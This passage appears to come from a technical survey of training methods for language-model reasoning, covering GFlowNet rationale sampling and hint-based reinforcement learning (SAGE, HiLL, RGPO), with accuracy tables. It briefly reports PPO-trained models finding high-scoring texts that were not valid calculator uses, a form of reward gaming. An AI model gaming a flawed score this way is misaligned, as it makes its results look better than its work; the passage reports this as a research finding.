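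The training method comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. If a rationale would score 0.02 by stopping now and 0.06 by stopping after one more sentence, the sampler should write the longer version three times as often. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the desired and actual ratios, summed over all pairs of stopping points. If the sampler writes both versions equally often, this pair adds (log 3)², or about 1.2, to the loss.

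This loss compares probabilities and does not require averaging over the sampler's own texts, so the training texts can come from any source without importance weights. Hu and colleagues trained on a mix of new samples, samples drawn at other temperatures, and previously saved texts.

"Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models" illustrates how GFlowNet training differs from reward maximization by asking GPT-J for a random whole number up to 100. After PPO training, the model gave valid numbers but still favored some of them, because every valid number earned the same reward. After GFlowNet training, it gave each number almost equally often.

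They then tested GPT-J on two reasoning tasks. The first was to tell whether a sentence about a film states a fact or an opinion, with only 10, 20 or 50 labeled examples. The second was to add and subtract several numbers with a calculator that accepts only two at a time. The arithmetic training data had 1,000 questions with answers, 50 worked solutions, and no five-number problems.

| Accuracy in % | Film, 10 labels | Film, 20 labels | Film, 50 labels | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
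|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | not tested | not tested | not tested | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
| GFlowNet, then fine-tuning | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The advantage disappeared by 50 labels on the film task, but on arithmetic it was large and extended to longer problems. PPO often found texts that scored highly but were not valid uses of the calculator. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the score, which did not distinguish good rationales from bad ones. They argue that when the score is unreliable, matching the whole distribution is safer than seeking its peak.

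They expected STaR and TRICE to do poorly on problems where correct rationales are hard to find, but did not test either method. Their results therefore show that posterior sampling has an advantage over PPO and ordinary fine-tuning, but not how it compares with filtered fine-tuning.

Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*, extended the approach to questions about images, where a rationale can be about 1,000 tokens long. Scoring every stopping point would have been too slow, so they computed the score at every eighth token and interpolated the scores in between. They also discarded samples that scored well below a reference rationale from a stronger model. Without this filter, training led the model to produce meaningless text that it considered highly probable.

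The 7-billion-parameter model from Sun and colleagues improved on its base model by 6.6% and on GRPO by 10.6%. Before this stage, they had fine-tuned the base model on rationales from stronger models, so the improvement over the base cannot be attributed to posterior sampling alone.

### Hints in reinforcement learning

GRPO learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails. Since 2025, researchers have added hints to such questions so that some attempts succeed, but they differ on whether to keep the hint in the prompt during the update. Keeping it gives a true policy gradient for the hinted question, but the model must then transfer what it learns to the original question. Removing it, as STaR does, trains the model on the original question, but with samples from the wrong distribution, because the model generated them with the hint.

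Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, keep the hint. In their method, SAGE, the model reads a reference solution and writes itself a short plan only after all its attempts at a question have failed. If the plan does not help, the program prompts the model for a more detailed one, with up to three levels of detail.

They also tested a version that sampled with the hint and removed it for the update, without an importance weight. On a set of very hard training problems, average accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 59.2% when the hint stayed. This is close to a direct test of STaR's shortcut, but STaR trains only on successes, while GRPO also lowers the probability of failed attempts, which is riskier when the samples come from a different distribution.

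#### Measuring dependence on the hint

A hint that gives away the solution produces right answers but may teach the model little. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with a quantity they call hint reliance:

log p(r | x, hint) − log p(r | x)

This is the negative logarithm of the importance weight that STaR omits. If a rationale is equally likely with and without the hint, its weight is 1 and its reliance is 0. Averaged over right hinted rationales, the reliance is exactly

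log(pass rate with hint / pass rate without) + KL divergence

where the divergence runs from the hinted model's right rationales to the unhinted posterior. In the earlier example for question A, the pass rates are 0.9 and 0.5, so the first term is 0.59. The second is 0.52, for a total reliance of 1.11.

Since a KL divergence cannot be negative, the unhinted pass rate is at least the hinted one times e^(−reliance). For question A, this lower bound is 0.30, and the actual rate is 0.5. The bound describes only the current model, so it does not prove that training on the hinted question will improve performance on the original one. On a very hard question, the reliance must also be large. If the hint raises the pass rate from 0.001 to 0.5, the reliance is at least log 500, or about 6.2.

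Xia and colleagues' method, HiLL, trains a second model to write hints from a failed attempt and a reference solution. A hint earns a high reward if it leads to a mixture of right and wrong attempts and the right ones have low reliance on the hint. In practice, they divide the reliance by the length of the rationale, so the bound is more a motivation for the method than a guarantee.

With the penalty, HiLL's hint for a geometry problem about a moving line segment was an 18-word suggestion to express the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. Without the penalty, the hint was 108 words long and set up the coordinates and equations. The longer hint raised the pass rate to 0.38, compared with 0.13 for the shorter one, but training with the penalty produced better models. The table shows their average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, without hints.

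| Method, accuracy in % | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| SAGE | 23.9 | 42.3 |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 |

On the Qwen model, SAGE took 2.3 times as long to train as GRPO, and HiLL took about 2.6 times as long per step. Liao and colleagues found that hints helped most where the model was weakest. The Llama model never solved 40.2% of the training problems during GRPO training, and SAGE reduced this to 30.0%. For a stronger Qwen3 model, the share under GRPO was only 1.3%.

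Other methods give the model the beginning of a reference solution as a hint and let it write the rest. The model did not write the hint tokens, so the usual probability ratio has no natural denominator for them. *ADHint* (2025) follows earlier work in setting the denominator to 1, so if the current model gives a hint token a probability of 0.2, the ratio is also 0.2. A true importance weight would divide by the token's probability under whatever process wrote it.

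#### Hinted answers as new training targets

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, October 2026) introduces RGPO, the closest recent relative of rationalization. Like STaR, RGPO removes the hint before training and uses no importance weight, but it differs in how much it reveals and what it keeps.

1. The model attempts each problem without a hint, and these attempts go into an ordinary GRPO update.
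2. If every attempt fails, the next pass through the data reveals one more segment of the reference solution. If any succeeds, it reveals one segment less.
3. The model makes further attempts with the hint. The program keeps one only if it scores higher than every unhinted attempt.
4. The model is fine-tuned on the answers it kept, with the original prompt.

Replacing some unhinted attempts with hinted ones makes a success more likely whenever the pass rate is higher with a hint. If the pass rate is 0.001 without a hint and 0.3 with one, eight unhinted attempts produce at least one correct answer 0.8% of the time, while four unhinted and four hinted attempts do so 76% of the time.

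A simulation tested what each part of RGPO contributes. Each hard problem required four difficult decisions, and the reference solutions were wrong about three of the eight kinds of difficult decision. GRPO solved none of the hard test problems, while RGPO solved 99.5%. A model trained directly on the flawed references solved 12.8%, and RGPO without the check on hinted answers solved roughly as many. When the full solution was always in the prompt during training, the model learned to copy the answer and scored at chance without the hint. RGPO accepted only about seven hinted answers per run, which was enough because the same decisions recurred across problems. A varied set of real problems would favor the method less.

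RGPO averaged 26.8% on four benchmarks of real mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 19.7% for GRPO and 21.8% for HINT, the best earlier hint-based method tested. Nearly all of its lead over HINT came from three of the benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the hardest, RGPO scored 5.1% and HINT scored 4.9%.

These results seem to conflict with SAGE's finding that removing the hint does harm. One likely reason is that Phan, Hegde and colleagues train only on successful hinted attempts, alongside a normal update on unhinted ones, while SAGE's variant applied the full GRPO update to all hinted samples, including failures. The models and training problems also differed, so the comparison does not settle whether a hint should stay in the prompt.
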